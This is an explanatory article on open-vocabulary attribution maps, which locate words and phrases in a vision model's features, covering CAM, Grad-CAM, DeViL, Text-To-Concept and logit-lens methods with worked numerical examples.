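# Open-Vocabulary Attribution Maps: Locating Words and Phrases in a Vision Model's Features

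## What is an open-vocabulary attribution map?

An open-vocabulary attribution map is a heatmap over an image that shows where a vision model's internal features match a chosen word or phrase. An attribution map gives each place in an image a score for some output or query. "Open vocabulary" means the query can be any word or phrase, not only a name from a fixed list. Researchers use these maps to find out what a model has learned beyond the answers it can give.

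In *DeVil*, Dani, Rio-Torto and colleagues (2023) gave a photo of a cat and a dog to a ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier trained to sort pictures into the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet collection. Their maps for "cat" and "dog" distinguished the two animals, and their map for "animal" covered both, even though "animal" is not one of the 1,000 classes and the classifier cannot give it as an answer. The ability to locate "animal" may have come from the classifier's features or from the components that the researchers added on top of them.

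### From photo to label

A photo enters ResNet-50 as a square of 224 by 224 pixels and passes through a stack of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the previous layer's numbers. Training sets the weights that determine these computations, adjusting them in small steps to bring the network's answers closer to the labels of about 1.28 million images. In the design from *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015), the last of these layers produces a 7 by 7 grid with a vector, or list, of 2,048 numbers at each place. Such a grid of vectors is called a *feature map*. Each place corresponds roughly to a patch of 32 by 32 pixels, though its numbers also depend on the surroundings. Each of the 2,048 positions in the list, called a channel, responds to some visual pattern that proved useful in training.

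Pooling averages the feature map's 49 vectors into one, the *pooled feature*, which records the patterns in the photo but not their locations. The classification layer then computes a score for each class by multiplying each number in the pooled feature by a weight for that class and adding up the products. Finally, a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Everything before the classification layer is called the *backbone*, and the fixed list of classes is called the *label set*.

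ImageNet's label set deliberately leaves out "animal". Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) explain in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* that they took the classes from WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns in a hierarchy, and chose them so that no class is an ancestor of another. Because "tiger cat" is a class, "cat" and "animal" can't be. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024) point out in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* that some classes break this rule, since both elephant classes also fall under "tusker". They also ran a vision model on the "tiger cat" training images, and it classified nearly a quarter as tigers. A class name is therefore only a rough guide to what a classifier learned for that class.

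### Maps for classes

Pooling throws away the "where", and a class activation map, or CAM, recovers it. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, noticed that the averaging and the weighting can change places. Write $f_k(x,y)$ for the number in channel $k$ at place $(x,y)$, and $w_k^c$ for the weight that class $c$ gives to channel $k$. Leaving aside a constant that the classification layer may add, the score of the class is

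$$S_c=\sum_k w_k^c\,\frac{1}{49}\sum_{x,y} f_k(x,y)=\frac{1}{49}\sum_{x,y} M_c(x,y),\qquad M_c(x,y)=\sum_k w_k^c f_k(x,y).$$

$M_c$ is the class activation map. Its average is the class score, and it can be enlarged to the size of the photo to make a heatmap. Suppose a toy network has two places and two channels, the first channel for stripes and the second for drooping ears. The left place holds (3, 0) and the right place holds (0, 2). With weights (2, −1), the map for "tiger cat" is 6 on the left and −2 on the right, so its score is 2. With weights (−1, 3), the map for "boxer" is −3 on the left and 6 on the right, so its score is 1.5.

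CAM requires a network that pools and then classifies in one linear step. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, dropped that requirement. Their method starts from an output $y^c$, say the score for "tiger cat", and computes its gradient, which is the rate at which the score would change if a given number in the feature map rose slightly. The average gradient over all places in channel $k$ serves as that channel's weight $\alpha_k^c$, and the map is

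$$L^c=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big),$$

where $A^k$ is channel $k$ of the feature map and ReLU replaces negative values by zero, so that only evidence in favour of the class remains. For a network built like ResNet-50 the weights come out proportional to $w_k^c$, and the result is the CAM without its negative parts. Selvaraju and colleagues also used a photo with a cat and a dog: the map for "tiger cat" fell on the cat and the map for "boxer" on the dog.

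Both methods have to start from a number that the model computes. CAM needs a row of weights from the classification layer, which in ResNet-50 has 1,000 rows, none of them for "animal". Grad-CAM can use any differentiable output as $y^c$, including a word in the output of a captioning model, but ResNet-50 outputs only class scores. A partial workaround is to add up the scores of all the animal classes, which WordNet lists, and draw a map for the sum, but this fails for "snow" because no set of classes adds up to it.

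Zhou and colleagues drew maps for short phrases in 2015. For each phrase, they trained a new linear detector on the pooled features to distinguish images whose captions contained the phrase from random images whose captions contained no relevant words. They then replaced the class weights with the detector's weights. Each additional phrase requires another set of examples and another round of training.

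A class map also does not show what the highlighted evidence is. *TextCAM* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained two small classifiers on one frozen backbone, one to tell cubes from balls and one to tell red from blue. Their Grad-CAM maps were nearly identical because both covered the object, so a reader could not have told from the maps alone which classifier was for shape and which was for colour.

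### Pictures and phrases in one space

To accept any phrase without new examples, a method needs some way to compare images with text. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, a model with an image encoder and a text encoder that both turn their input into a vector in the same space. CLIP was trained on 400 million pairs of images and accompanying texts from the internet. Each training step takes a batch of $N$ pairs and computes the similarity of every image to every text, which gives $N \times N$ combinations. Training raises the similarity of the $N$ true pairs and lowers that of the $N^2-N$ mismatched ones. Radford and colleagues used a batch size of 32,768, so each step covers about a billion combinations.

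The measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors,

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|},$$

which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they stand at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Suppose the space had only two dimensions, and a photo of a dog had the vector (4, 3), the phrase "an animal" (3, 4) and the phrase "a bridge" (4, −3). All three have length 5. The photo and "an animal" then have a cosine of (12 + 12)/25 = 0.96, while the photo and "a bridge" reach only (16 − 9)/25 = 0.28. Doubling the photo's vector to (8, 6) changes neither figure, since only direction counts.

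The features of an ImageNet classifier do not live in this space. Nothing in their training pulled them towards any text, and there is no reason why the seventh number in one list should mean the same as the seventh number in the other. A separately trained component, the *translator*, has to bridge the gap. Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023), in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, used a single linear layer for the purpose, while Dani and colleagues used a larger network that passes features on to a language model. In outline, the map for a query $q$ is

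$$M_q(x,y)=s\big(q,\;T(f(x,y))\big),$$

where $f(x,y)$ is the vector at one place, $T$ is the translator, and $s$ is a cosine similarity or the probability that a language model gives to the phrase.

In the linear case, this closely resembles CAM. If $T(f)=W^{\top}f+b$ and the score is a plain dot product with the text vector $e_q$, then $M_q(x,y)$ equals $(We_q)\cdot f(x,y)$ plus a constant. The vector $We_q$ takes the place of the missing row of class weights. However, the classifier uses its own row for "tiger cat" to make decisions, but it doesn't use the vector for "animal", which comes from CLIP and the translator.

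### Three kinds of concept outside the label set

How surprising a good map is depends on how much the training could have taught the classifier about the query.

"Animal" is a grouping of labelled classes, so an image's class label determines whether it belongs to the group. *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* (2026) uses this to label images without anyone looking at them. Its method looks up the WordNet ancestors of each ImageNet class, checks them against 55 broad categories such as plant, tool and vehicle, and labels every image of the class accordingly. A classifier that names the classes correctly therefore has the information about the grouping in some form. There are signs that it also treats the members of a group alike. *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* (2017) reports that ImageNet classifiers' confusions between classes follow the same groupings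 as WordNet, although their training did not use the hierarchy.

Snow and smiles, by contrast, appear in the training images, but no label mentions them or determines whether they are present. ImageNet gives each image one label, even when the image shows several things. Kisel and colleagues show a photo from the class "computer mouse" that contains objects from at least 11 other classes, and they estimate that 15 to 21 percent of the validation images (a set held back for testing) show more than one class. That estimate counts only things that have their own class. Training encourages a classifier to represent snow as far as this helps it distinguish labels, perhaps sled dogs from other dogs, but there is no obvious reason for it to represent snow beyond that. Dani and colleagues nonetheless show a map for "smile" produced from an ImageNet ResNet-50. Papers often describe success on such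 queries as "zero-shot", which can wrongly suggest that the concepts were absent from the training images. *CE-FAM* (2025), which presents a method for finding concept regions, specifies that training included pictures of its unseen concepts but not their labels.

Some queries name things that the training images rarely show, such as a foldable smartphone, since the challenge set dates from 2012. Written words are a subtler case. Dani and colleagues queried "pizza" on an image in which the word appeared as text. The CLIP backbones, which had learned from captions, located the word, but the ImageNet ResNet-50 did not. This is only one image, but the result fits the training, since sorting photos into object classes does little to teach a network to connect the letters with the dish. The formula returns a number for every location whatever the phrase, so a map for "foldable smartphone" will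 always have a brightest spot, quite possibly on anything with a flat, shiny screen.

### Three claims that a map might support

Someone who sees the map for "animal" cover the cat and the dog could conclude any of three things.

The *content claim* is that the concept is present at the highlighted place in the image, for example that there is an animal there. Anyone can check this by looking at the photo, without the classifier. The *encoding claim* is that the classifier's features carry information about the concept, so that one could tell from the 2,048 numbers whether they come from an animal. This claim is about the classifier's behaviour over many images, so no single photo can establish it. The *use claim* is that the classifier's output depends on the concept, so that changing only what the features carry about "animal" would change the scores.

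The content claim can be true while the encoding claim is false. Suppose the features at the two highlighted places register fur, and the translator has learned from captions that fur goes with the word "animal". The map is then right about this photo but would fail on a beetle. *Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) describes the same problem for probes, which are small models trained to read a concept from another model's features. A probe can score well by learning something that merely goes along with the concept. For "animal", the example depends on a strict reading of "encode", in which all animals must share one signal. A classifier that names beetles and lizards correctly may lack that signal, but it carries the information in some form because its labels can be grouped into animals and non-animals. There is no such guarantee for "smile", so the features may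 not encode it in any form.

The encoding claim can also be true while the use claim is false. Let $v$ be a *concept vector* for "animal", a direction in feature space that stands for the concept. Moving the pooled feature by a step $t$ along $v$ changes the score of class $c$ by $t\sum_k w_k^c v_k$. If that sum is zero for "tiger cat", the features encode "animal" but it doesn't affect the "tiger cat" score. In a milder and probably more common case, each step raises the scores of "tiger cat" and "boxer" by the same amount, say 2. The gap between them doesn't change, so "animal" doesn't affect the choice between cat and dog, though it may well decide between "tiger cat" and "laptop". A use claim therefore has to specify the output.

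Only one of these claims implies another in general. Evidence that the classifier uses a concept is also evidence that its features encode it, because the classifier computes the class scores from the features alone. If a china figurine replaced the dog, the content claim would be false at that spot, but the classifier might still encode "animal" there and use it to predict a breed.

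## How can a language model score a phrase at each place in an image?

The maps for "cat", "dog" and "animal" come from DeViL, a method by Dani and colleagues for describing an existing vision model's features in words. DeViL connects the vision model to a language model, which can assign a probability to any text. Given the features from one place in an image, the language model can describe that place or compute the probability of a particular phrase there. Computing that probability at every place gives a map for the phrase.

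### From features to text

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. DeViL uses OPT-125M, a small language model with 125 million weights and no input for images. However, OPT-125M turns every token into a vector before processing it, so a researcher can also insert vectors that correspond to no word. DeViL inserts ten of these, the *prefix tokens*, before the text. The translator has to compute ten vectors that make OPT-125M continue with a fitting description.

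During training, a photo goes through the backbone, and DeViL takes the feature maps of several layers. In ResNet-50 these include layers 21, 39 and 49, the last of which comes directly before the network's own pooling. DeViL pools each feature map separately. The layers differ in their number of channels, so a linear layer converts every pooled feature to the same length. The translator, a transformer with 12 layers, receives the converted features together with ten trainable vectors, which take up information from the features as they pass through it. DeViL passes the ten resulting outputs on as prefix tokens and discards the rest.

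The training material is CC3M, a collection of 3 million images from the web with their captions. If a caption consists of the tokens $t_1,\dots,t_K$ and the prefix tokens are $\hat p_1,\dots,\hat p_{10}$, training maximises

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_{\mathrm{LM}}\big(t_k \mid \hat p_1,\dots,\hat p_{10},\,t_1,\dots,t_{k-1}\big),$$

the log probability of the caption, one token at a time. Only the translator's weights change, about 88 million of them. The backbone has to stay frozen because the descriptions should be about the network as it was. Freezing the language model as well keeps the training short, at 24 hours on one A100 graphics processor.

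### Training on averages, querying single places

A CC3M caption describes a whole image and doesn't link its words to places, so DeViL trains on pooled features, usually from several layers at once. But a map requires scoring a single vector from a single layer, and a translator trained only on averages from all layers together might produce nonsense for such an input.

To narrow the gap, Dani and colleagues randomly drop parts of the input during training. They drop each layer with a probability of 0.5, and drop each place in a feature map with the same probability before averaging the map. Unlike ordinary dropout, which removes individual numbers, their method removes whole vectors. If a random draw would remove everything, they draw again.

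An ablation compares the CIDEr scores of three versions of DeViL on a CLIP backbone. CIDEr measures how many words and short phrases a generated caption shares with human captions, giving more weight to rare ones.

| Training | Caption from the last layer only | Caption from all layers |
|---|---|---|
| No dropout | 4.7 | 82.6 |
| Dropping layers | 73.7 | 83.3 |
| Dropping layers and places | 75.9 | 86.3 |

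Without dropout, the translator does well on the combination of layers it trained on but fails almost completely on a single layer. Dropping layers during training fixes this because about 43 percent of the training examples then contain only one layer. With three layers, there are seven ways to keep at least one, and three of them keep exactly one.

The same calculation gives much worse odds for places. The last feature map of ResNet-50 has 49 of them, and dropping half leaves 24 or 25 on average. The chance that exactly one place remains is $49/2^{49}$, or less than one in ten trillion. Dropping places gives the translator more varied averages in training, but almost never the single places it has to translate when someone draws a map. The ablation doesn't test how well it translates them either, because the test captions describe whole images, so a gain of two points there is at most indirect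 evidence about single places.

Dani and colleagues also tested descriptions of image regions, using more than 50,000 human descriptions of the regions to which individual channels in various networks respond most strongly. DeViL reached a CIDEr of 33.7, against 25.1 for ClipCap, an earlier captioning model with a similar design. For this test, they trained DeViL on the region descriptions themselves and pooled the features of 15 masked images per channel. The result shows that the architecture can learn to describe regions from such descriptions. The paper relies mostly on example images to show that a translator trained on ordinary captions can also describe regions.

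### The map is a probability

After training, DeViL skips the averaging. Let $g_l(x)_{i,j}$ be the feature vector at place $(i,j)$ of layer $l$ for the image $x$, and let $f$ be the translator. The map for a query $q$ is

$$M_q^{\,l}(i,j)=p_{\mathrm{LM}}\big(q\mid f(g_l(x)_{i,j})\big).$$

The probability of a query with several tokens is the probability of the first token, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. This product is the probability that a description of the place *begins* with the query. Captions often begin with "a", so "dog" may get a low probability even where a dog is perfectly visible.

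A user can take queries from the descriptions DeViL generates. In one example, DeViL described a place in the last convolutional layer of an ImageNet ResNet-50 as "pizza on a wooden table" and the same place in an earlier layer as "a plate of food at the table". Dani and colleagues then mapped "pizza" in the later layer and "food" in the earlier one.

Some of the text DeViL generates can only come from the language model. For example, it described one place on a candle as "this is a candle that i have been using for a while". The features may well encode "candle", but the pixels can't show how long somebody has owned it. The language model's knowledge of what people tend to write also affects the probability it assigns to a query.

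An example with invented numbers, which is not from the paper, shows the effect. Suppose a photo shows a sled dog and some sky, and "sled dog" consists of two tokens. At a place on the dog, the language model gives "sled" a probability of 0.002 and then "dog" a probability of 0.5, so the phrase scores 0.002 × 0.5 = 0.001. At a place in the sky, "sled" gets only 0.00002, so the phrase scores 0.00002 × 0.5 = 0.00001. The single word "dog" scores 0.02 on the dog and 0.004 in the sky. The score for "dog" in the sky is therefore four times the score for "sled dog" on the sled dog.

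Word frequency and phrase length cause these differences in score, and neither depends on the photo. "Dog" is much more common in captions than "sled". The second token in "sled dog" halves the score, even though the dog is in plain view. Each added token multiplies the score by a number no greater than 1, so a longer query can never raise it.

To correct for this, one can divide the phrase's probability by the probability it would have without the image. One could estimate the latter by giving the translator the features of a black picture. With those features, "dog" might get 0.01, "sled" 0.00004, and "dog" after "sled" 0.5 again.

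| Query | On the dog | In the sky | Black picture | Dog ÷ black | Sky ÷ black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" | 0.02 | 0.004 | 0.01 | 2 | 0.4 |
| "sled dog" | 0.001 | 0.00001 | 0.00002 | 50 | 0.5 |

Now "sled dog" is clearly the better match for the dog, and neither query matches the sky. The factor of 0.5 cancels because it is the same with and without the image.

The correction divides every place in a map by the same number, because each query has a single baseline. A heatmap whose colours run from its own lowest to its own highest value therefore looks the same as before. Dani and colleagues report a photo in which the map for "aircraft" fell neatly on the object but the map for "airplane" did not. Word frequency alone can't explain that difference. The correction matters when someone compares two queries, or queries something that isn't in the image, such as the foldable smartphone.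 If the ratio stays below 1 even at the brightest spot, the features make the phrase less likely than a black picture does, and the heatmap alone would not show this.

### Does dividing by a baseline work?

DeViL does not make this correction, but *MASS* (Chung, Lim and colleagues, 2025) tests it on whole images. *MASS* scores a caption by averaging the logarithm of this ratio over the caption's tokens. In the example above, "sled dog" would get (ln 50 + ln 1)/2 ≈ 1.96 and "dog" would get ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Averaging keeps long captions from scoring higher just because they have more tokens. However, it can penalize short queries, since a second token that follows almost automatically from the first adds almost nothing to the sum and roughly halves the average.

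In their clearest test, Chung and colleagues took 723 greyscale pictures of 20 kinds of fruit and vegetables and compared two captions for each, such as "This tomato is gray" and "This tomato is red". Using plain probability, the captioning model OFA on average scored the usual colour above the visible one for a third of the kinds. After the correction, it did so for only one kind. The correction also raised accuracy from 66.8 to 76.7 percent on counting questions in which the right answers were large numbers and the wrong answers small ones. In image search, gender bias in the top result fell from 6.6 to 3.5 when the model retrieved captions for images, but rose from 8.2 to 9.2 when it retrieved images for captions.

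A black picture is a poor baseline for a query such as "night", because it is still a picture rather than the absence of one. *VLIS* (2023), which uses a similar ratio to guide text generation, averages over a black and a white picture. Chung and colleagues also considered averaging over many random photos but found it too slow, because each photo requires another run of the model.

A theoretical argument supports the slow option. *Revisiting the Role of Language Priors in Vision-Language Models* (2023) found that models favour common texts even on images from their own training data, and describes the model's estimate as $\hat P(t\mid i)=P(t\mid i)\,P(t)^{\beta}$, where $t$ is the text, $i$ the image, and $\beta$ the strength of the bias. Averaging this over all images gives $P(t)^{1+\beta}$. Dividing the estimate by that average leaves $P(t\mid i)/P(t)$, which does not depend on $\beta$.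 So if the formula is right, a baseline from the same model removes the bias whatever its strength, as long as it averages over enough images. A baseline made from word counts in a text collection would not do this.

Newer models still have this problem. *When Words Speak Louder than Images* (2026) treats the biases of the language component as a major source of error in models that combine images and text.

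### Different words at different layers

Because the translator was trained on single layers, DeViL can map the same word at several depths of a network. In a photo of a zebra, using a CLIP ResNet-50 backbone, Dani and colleagues located the animal with the word "zebra" at layer 49, "animal" at layer 39 and "pattern" at layer 21. "Pattern" did not work at layer 49, and "zebra" did not work at layer 21. A transformer backbone gave a similar sequence for a school bus, with "bus" at layer 12, "yellow" at layer 6 and "square" at layer 3.

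This agrees with the usual account of vision networks, in which early layers respond to colours, edges and textures, and later layers respond to objects. Dani and colleagues went beyond single photos by having DeViL describe CC3M images from one layer at a time and counting the words it used.

| Backbone | Layer | Adjectives (%) | Verbs (%) | Different words | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 49 | 6.30 | 6.66 | 5,228 | 71.2 |
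| | 39 | 6.69 | 6.43 | 4,395 | 54.1 |
| | 21 | 6.89 | 5.90 | 3,374 | 34.6 |
| CLIP transformer | 9 | 6.37 | 6.30 | 4,790 | 61.6 |
| | 6 | 7.60 | 5.78 | 4,115 | 44.1 |
| | 3 | 8.04 | 5.24 | 2,554 | 20.2 |

They read this as a shift from simple attributes in early layers to actions and relations in later ones. The trend in adjectives is consistent but small, only 0.6 percentage points for the ResNet. The drop in vocabulary is large, but it has another possible explanation. If the translator can extract little from an early layer, the language model will tend to write stock phrases, which use few different words. The low CIDEr scores fit that explanation just as well. The zebra maps are better evidence that layer 21 carries something specific, since "pattern" had a definite location there, but they come from one photo.

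The training captions also influence the wording. For an ImageNet photo of an elephant, DeViL wrote "an elephant in the wild" at layer 49 and "biological species" at layer 39. The CC3M captions used for training have general terms in place of many specific names, so a shift from specific to general wording may come partly from the captions as well as from the layer.

### Later ways of reading words from image patches

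Work since 2025 has mostly changed where the translation happens. *One Patch to Caption Them All* (Bianchi, Pacini et al., 2025) trains a text decoder without images, by having it reconstruct captions from their vectors in a space that images and texts share. To describe a region, the method averages the vectors of the region's patches. Image and text vectors occupy separate parts of the space, so the method then replaces the average with a weighted mixture of stored caption vectors, which the decoder turns into a sentence.

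Bianchi and colleagues tested this on the parts of photos over which people had moved a mouse while describing them aloud. Patches from an ordinary CLIP model gave a CIDEr of 10.9. The best result, 27.9, came from Talk2DINO, which connects text to DINOv2, a vision model trained on images alone. A single CLIP patch apparently holds little information about its own part of the image, so DeViL's maps of CLIP backbones also call for caution. The method needs features that already share a space with text, so it can't replace DeViL's translator for an ordinary ImageNet classifier.

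Other researchers look inside vision-language models, which answer questions about images in text. Typically, a vision encoder divides the image into patches, and a small connecting network turns each patch into a vector that a large language model processes alongside the words of the question. These vectors are called visual tokens. A technique called the logit lens applies the language model's output layer, normally used to choose the next word, to each visual token. This gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary at every patch, much like DeViL's map but without an added translator.

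In an early test on 170 photos, *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) found that only 23.7 percent of the patches on an object gave the correct name of its class as the top word, even in the best layer for each photo. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2026), in *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models*, point out that this is probably because the usual training rewards correct words in the answer but does not directly train visual tokens to keep describing their own patches. They added a training term that raises the probability of "cat" at patches inside a box around the cat and lowers it elsewhere. To score the maps, they turned them into outlines of the object and measured the overlap with the true outline. On RefCOCO, a standard test for locating objects from descriptions, adding this term to the same fine-tuning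 raised the overlap from 61.2 to 67.8 percent for LLaVA-v1.5 and from 65.1 to 71.2 percent for Qwen2.5-VL. Because the sharper maps come from retrained models, they are not evidence about what the original models encoded.

The logit lens scores one token at a time, so phrases again need special treatment. *CircuitProbe* (2025) adds up the probabilities of the pieces of a word. Adding avoids the penalty for length, but it would give high scores to places that match only part of a phrase. With the invented numbers from before, "sled" and "dog" add up to 0.022 on the sled dog, and a pug in an image with no sled would score nearly as much. *Angular Supervision for Visual Object Grounding in Autoregressive Vision-Language Models* (2026) averages the output vectors of the pieces into one direction and normalises the comparison so that visual tokens with unusually large vectors don't dominate the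 map.

Earlier words can also affect the maps of later ones. In an example from *Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs* (2025), the map for "fork" also had highlights caused by "plate", which the model had written earlier in its answer. The method estimates this interference and removes it.

Words appear across layers in a less consistent order here than in DeViL's examples. *Encoded but Unused* (2026) applied the logit lens to LLaVA and found that patches on a plate produced no useful words until the middle layers, where they produced "plate", "white" and "round". For a hat and a bowl, the object's name was already the top word in the earliest layers, and "red" and "glass" appeared later. This doesn't contradict DeViL, because these are layers of the language model, which runs after the vision encoder has finished.

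A more basic objection to using next-word probabilities is that the word likely to come next may not describe what is there. In *LatentLens*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) show an image containing the written word "couch", where the logit lens gave "potato". Their method instead compares each visual token with the vectors that the language model produces for words in about 3 million captions, and returns the nearest ones by cosine similarity. It doesn't multiply token probabilities, so it avoids the length penalty. Across 15 models, an AI judge rated an average of 68 percent of visual tokens as interpretable with this method, compared with 24 percent with the logit lens. The low figures in earlier work were therefore partly due to the method used to read the tokens.

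The 68 percent figure overstates how many tokens would be useful for drawing maps. The judge counted a token as interpretable if any of its five nearest words fitted, and a word could fit by naming something elsewhere in the image. Krojer and colleagues also did not study whether the words they found affect the models' answers.

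## How can a classifier's features be compared directly with text?

DeViL scores a phrase by its probability under a language model. Text-To-Concept, a method by Moayeri and colleagues, works without a language model. It uses a linear translator to convert a classifier's features into CLIP image vectors, then takes their cosine similarity with the CLIP vector of a phrase. Once the translator is trained, a new query needs only a few passes through CLIP's text encoder.

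### Fitting the translator

The training data are pairs of vectors. Moayeri and colleagues run each ImageNet training image through the classifier's backbone, which gives the pooled feature $\bar f(x)$, and through the image encoder of CLIP ViT-B/16, a transformer version of CLIP, which gives a vector $c(x)$. They then choose a matrix $W$ and a vector $b$ that minimise

$$\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\big\|W^{\top}\bar f(x)+b-c(x)\big\|^2,$$

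the average squared distance between the translated vector and the real CLIP vector over the set of images $D$. No labels or captions appear in this formula. Text comes in only through CLIP, whose text vectors already share a space with $c(x)$. For ResNet-50, $W$ has 2,048 × 512 entries, so the translator has about a million trainable numbers, against 88 million in DeViL's. It also needs fairly little data. In tests with another ResNet as the target instead of CLIP, a random fifth of the ImageNet training images was roughly enough.

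Moayeri and colleagues allow only affine maps, which have the form $T(f)=W^{\top}f+b$, because a more flexible translator could change what the features mean. An affine map can stretch, mix or drop channels, but it can't compute nonlinear combinations of them. Suppose one channel responds to stripes and another to hooves. No affine map of the two gives a high number when exactly one of them is active and a low number otherwise. A more flexible translator could learn to do this, and its user might then credit the classifier with a concept that only the translator had computed. Some of this danger remains with an affine map, since it can still pick a faint signal out of 2,048 channels.

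Moayeri and colleagues measured the translator's fit on test images with $R^2$, the share of the variation in the target vectors that it predicts. A perfect translator has an $R^2$ of 1, and one that always outputs the average vector has 0. $R^2$ was above 0.6 for many pairs of models. Most of these pairs don't involve CLIP, so the result describes how similar vision models are in general rather than how well any one classifier translates into CLIP's space. Up to 40 percent of the variation in these pairs is also unexplained, and it could include information necessary for some queries.

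Their second measure, retained accuracy, is less strict. They passed the translated features to the target model's own classification layer and divided the resulting accuracy by the target's accuracy with its own features. By this measure, many models' features translated well into CLIP's space, but CLIP's features translated less well into other models' spaces. Moayeri and colleagues attribute this to the length of the vectors, since it is harder to predict many numbers from few than the reverse. A translator can lose a lot of detail and still keep most of the accuracy, because classification only requires the right class to score highest.

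### Turning a phrase into a vector

To turn a text query into a vector, Moayeri and colleagues insert it into seven templates, such as "a bad photo of the {}" and "art of the {}", encode each sentence with CLIP and average the vectors. Averaging makes the result less dependent on one choice of words. For a setting such as "in a tree", they also insert the name of every ImageNet class, which gives 7,000 sentences, but they got similar results using the word "object" instead of the class names.

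Cosines for different queries, like DeViL's probabilities, cannot be compared directly. When Moayeri and colleagues search a collection for dogs on a beach at sunset, they therefore keep an image only if its cosine for every concept is at least three standard deviations above that concept's average over the collection. This serves much the same purpose as dividing a probability by a baseline. CLIP's text encoder also often ignores negations, so a map for "no snow" may well highlight the snow. For this reason, they query "skis" and "snow" separately when they want skis without snow.

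With this translator, ImageNet classifiers recognise many concepts outside their label sets. But Moayeri and colleagues tested this on pooled features, which give one score per image, while an attribution map requires a score for each location in the image.

### From one score to a map

For a network that averages its feature map, the one score already contains a map. Let $f_1,\dots,f_N$ be the vectors at the $N$ places, so that $N=49$ for ResNet-50 and $\bar f$ is their average. As in CAM, the averaging can come last, and the constant $b$ doesn't prevent this:

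$$T(\bar f)=W^{\top}\Big(\frac1N\sum_{i} f_i\Big)+b=\frac1N\sum_{i}\big(W^{\top}f_i+b\big)=\frac1N\sum_{i}T(f_i).$$

If the text vector $e_q$ has length 1, the cosine for the whole image is therefore

$$\cos\big(e_q,T(\bar f)\big)=\frac{e_q\cdot T(\bar f)}{\|T(\bar f)\|}=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{e_q\cdot T(f_i)}{N\,\|T(\bar f)\|}.$$

Each term in the sum is the contribution of one place.

This example uses a toy image with four places and two channels, a translator that changes nothing ($W$ is the identity and $b=0$), and the text vector $e_q=(1,0)$. The average of the four vectors below is (0.3, 0.5), which has length 0.583, so the image's cosine with $e_q$ is 0.3/0.583 = 0.514. Each place's contribution is its first number divided by 4 × 0.583.

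| Place | Feature | Contribution | Cosine of the place alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.386 | 0.994 |
| 2 | (0.1, 0.8) | 0.043 | 0.124 |
| 3 | (0.2, 0.7) | 0.086 | 0.275 |
| 4 | (0, 0.4) | 0 | 0 |

The contributions add up to the image's score of 0.514, apart from rounding, and the first place supplies three quarters of it. The last column gives a separate cosine for each place, which seems a more obvious way to draw a map, but neither the sum of these cosines (1.393) nor their average (0.348) equals the image's score.

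The two kinds of map can also have different brightest spots. If the fourth feature is changed to (0.1, 0), a weak response that points exactly along the text vector, its own cosine becomes 1, the highest in the image, but it contributes only 0.049 to the new score, compared with 0.437 from the first place. A cosine depends only on direction, so a patch of blank wall with almost no response can have as high a cosine as the object itself.

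*Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (2026) describes a method that scores each image patch separately. It takes the 49 patch vectors from CLIP's ResNet-50, scales each to length 1 and converts it linearly into scores for a list of concepts. It then divides the scores at each patch by the largest absolute value there and subtracts their average. The division gives every patch at least one concept with a score of 1 or −1 before the subtraction, even if the patch contains little. The resulting map can still help locate things, but its values are not shares of the image's score.

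The constant $b$ also adds the same amount, $e_q\cdot b/(N\|T(\bar f)\|)$, to the contribution of every place. With $b=(0.2,0)$ in the original example, the score rises to 0.707 and the fourth place contributes 0.071, although its feature has no component in the direction of the query. As with dividing by a baseline, a heatmap scaled to its own range doesn't change, but one that hides all negative values, as Grad-CAM does, could change considerably. The effect is worse when the cosine is computed separately for each place, because a place with no response is translated into $b$ itself, whose cosine with the query is 1 in this example.

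A place's contribution also differs from the amount by which the score would fall without that place. If the second feature in the original example became (0, 0), the score would rise from 0.514 to 0.676, even though that place's contribution was positive. The feature (0.1, 0.8) adds a little in the direction of the query but a lot in another direction, which lengthens the pooled vector and so lowers the cosine. Measuring a place's effect on the score requires removing it and computing the score again.

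### Who has published the spatial step?

*Visualizing Deep Similarity Networks* (Stylianou, Souvenir and Pless, 2019) presents this decomposition for the cosine between two images and applies it to networks that recognise landmarks, faces and hotel rooms. For two photos from different hotels, the maps showed that similar light fixtures on the headboards accounted for much of the similarity. Replacing the second image's pooled feature with a text vector and translating the first image's features gives the formula above.

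Because the contributions add up, the sum over part of an image is that part's share of the match. They could therefore search for photos of buildings with similar archways by ranking the photos on the archway region alone. For networks that take the maximum of each channel instead of the average, they assigned each maximum to the location it came from and split ties evenly. In the original toy example, max pooling gives (0.9, 0.8), and the whole score for the query (1, 0) goes to the first location.

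The derivation fails for many vision transformers. These models process the image patches together with an extra vector, the *class token*, which collects information from the patches over many layers. The classifier uses only the final class token, which isn't an average of the final patch vectors, so translating those vectors one by one doesn't divide the score among the patches.

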